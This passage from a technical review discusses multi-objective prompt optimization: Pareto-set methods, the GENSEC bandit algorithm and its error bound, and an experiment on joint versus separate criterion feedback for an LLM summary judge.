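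*MOAE* (2026), a method for improving agents, keeps the non-dominated candidates (the Pareto set) throughout the search and applies the user's preferences only at deployment. This is convenient when customers want different balances of speed and accuracy, but less suitable for a requirement that all customers share. A prompt that leaks private data in half its replies still belongs to the Pareto set if it gives more correct answers than any other candidate, so the company would also need to set a limit on leaks.

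### Finding the best prompt within a limit

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits*, study how to find the prompt with the highest main score among those that meet a limit on another score. They start with a fixed list of prompts and a fixed number of tests. The name "bandit" comes from slot machines, because the task resembles finding the best of several machines with a limited number of pulls. Their algorithm, GENSEC, works in rounds:

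1. It tests the remaining prompts on randomly chosen examples.
2. It estimates both scores for each prompt.
3. It ranks the prompts that seem to meet the limit by their main score, then places the others after them, ranked by how close they come to the limit.
4. It keeps a set number of prompts from the top of the ranking and drops the rest.

The rounds continue until one prompt is left.

If at least 83% of citations had to be supported, the four prompts in the earlier example would rank X, Z, Y, W. W, the most accurate prompt, comes last because it falls below the minimum. If the algorithm kept two prompts, it would test X and Z further, although X dominates Z. If the minimum were 95%, every prompt would fail, and the ranking would be Y, X, Z, W. The algorithm would still favor the prompts closest to the minimum, whereas a rule that gives every failure a zero would score them all the same.

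Li and colleagues prove that the chance of missing the best prompt falls exponentially as the number of tests grows, if the scores depend linearly on known features of the prompts. How fast it falls depends on the smallest gap

$$\Delta(x)=\min\big\{\max\big(\tau-\mu_2(x),\ \mu_1(x^*)-\mu_1(x)\big),\ \mu_2(x^*)-\tau\big\},$$

where $\mu_1$ is the main score, $\mu_2$ the limited score, $\tau$ the limit and $x^*$ the best prompt that meets it. The first part measures how clearly another prompt $x$ loses, either by missing the limit or by having a lower main score. The second part is the best prompt's own margin above the limit. X clears the 83% limit by only 2 points, so no gap can exceed 2 points, even for W, which misses the limit by 3. Halving the smallest gap roughly quadruples the number of tests needed for the same guarantee.

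The experiments used two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and two task models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. The main score measured the overlap between the model's summary and a reference summary, and prompts also had to meet a limit on brevity. With 100 candidate prompts and enough tests, GENSEC reached more than 80% of the best permitted prompt's score on CNN/DailyMail with Llama 3, and more than 90% on XSum with Gemma. A baseline that tested all prompts equally reached between 20% and 50%. GENSEC's advantage was larger in these two combinations of dataset and model than in the other two.

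The baseline's summaries were not necessarily poor, because a chosen prompt scored zero if it missed the limit. On XSum with Gemma and an average of ten tests per prompt, the baseline averaged 0.044 and the simpler version of GENSEC averaged 0.143. The baseline would average about 0.044 if it chose a good prompt that met the limit in 3 of 10 runs and one that missed it in the other 7.

The evaluation was also lenient, since a prompt counted as meeting the limit if it reached 90% of it. That is reasonable for brevity, but it would lower a floor of 95% valid JSON to 85.5%. Li and colleagues mention safety as a possible constraint but didn't test it. GENSEC also doesn't write prompts, so an optimizer first has to produce a list that contains a good one.

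### Feedback on several criteria

The methods described so far use several criteria to choose among prompts, but a developer can also include them in the feedback that guides each rewrite. *When Gradients Collide* (Darshan and Divekar, 2026) tested this with prompts for a model judge that rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency with the article. For each criterion, the seed prompt contained only the instruction "Rate from 1 to 5". Darshan and Divekar used Spearman correlation to compare the judge's ranking of the summaries with human ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order.

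Darshan and Divekar's optimizer extended TextGrad's steps of critique, advice and rewriting. They tried four versions that handled the criteria separately or together at different stages, and a fifth that optimized a separate prompt for each criterion. They tested each version with and without a validation gate, making ten configurations, and ran each configuration three times for 12 steps. Qwen3-8B was the judge, and a much larger Qwen3 model handled the other tasks.

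In six of the 10 configurations, no step beat the seed prompt. In the other four, the gains ranged from 0.007 to 0.031. These gains are probably a little inflated because they come from the best step of each configuration. The largest, from 0.274 to 0.305, came from optimizing separate prompts with the gate.

The gate accepted a rewrite only if the average size of the judge's errors on validation data did not increase. Without the gate, one configuration's correlation fell from 0.283 to 0.184 by the seventh step. With it, the correlations mostly stayed level, but it couldn't produce gains from poor candidates. A rewrite could also pass the gate without improving the reported result, because the gate checked the size of the errors and the result was a correlation between rankings.

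### Why joint optimization stalled

Darshan and Divekar propose two explanations. The first is that advice becomes vaguer when one model covers all the criteria at once. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate, from 1 to 10, how well each piece of advice focused on a given criterion. The average was 9.0 when the advising model handled one criterion at a time and 3.7 when it handled all four. The rewriting model followed the advice closely in every version, so the researchers blame the advice.

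The way this drop was measured may explain part of it. The rating instructions gave a low score to advice that mostly addressed other criteria, and advice had to fit into three paragraphs, so specific, useful advice on all four criteria could score badly on each. Focused advice also wasn't enough to produce a gain, because the version that handled every stage separately never beat the seed.

The second explanation is that instructions interfere with one another when they share a prompt. To test this, Darshan and Divekar took the best instruction for each criterion from the separate searches and put all four in one prompt. The combined prompt had an average correlation of 0.220, compared with 0.305 for the separately optimized prompts and 0.284 for the generic seed. They also tried five other ways of choosing the instructions, and every combined prompt did worse than the seed. Having the judge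 rate four criteria at once doesn't explain the drop by itself, because the seed prompt did about as well with all the criteria together as with each on its own.

They suspect that long instructions draw attention away from short ones. The fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens, while the relevance instruction still had about four. But from the seed to the combined prompt, the correlation for relevance rose from 0.208 to 0.257, while the correlation for consistency fell from 0.256 to 0.105. Length may matter, but it doesn't explain this pattern by itself.

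Results were more encouraging with stronger models. With DeepSeek v4 models and the gate, all five versions improved on their seeds. The focus ratings fell almost as sharply as before, from 8.8 to about 4.3, yet the versions with joint advice still gained 0.026 and 0.039. Separate prompts gained the most, from 0.287 to 0.403, but they started much lower. The best version with a single prompt for all four criteria reached 0.429. Vague advice, as measured by the focus ratings, therefore doesn't prevent improvement, and a single prompt can do better than several separate ones.

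Interference could be either milder or worse in the support assistant than in this judge. The judge outputs four separate numbers, while the assistant's format, citation and length rules all apply to the same reply, so they have more opportunity to conflict. But meeting some of the assistant's criteria also helps meet others, such as when the scorer needs a readable JSON object to find the answer. The judge experiment also protected the output format from rewriting, and it used one dataset and one type of optimizer. Darshan and Divekar limit their claims to the larger effects because they had only three runs per configuration.

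The interference result is still a reason to be careful about optimizing a prompt in pieces. If the support company improves its citation rule in one search and its refusal rule in another, it should test the combined prompt on every requirement before using it, even if each rule did well on its own.
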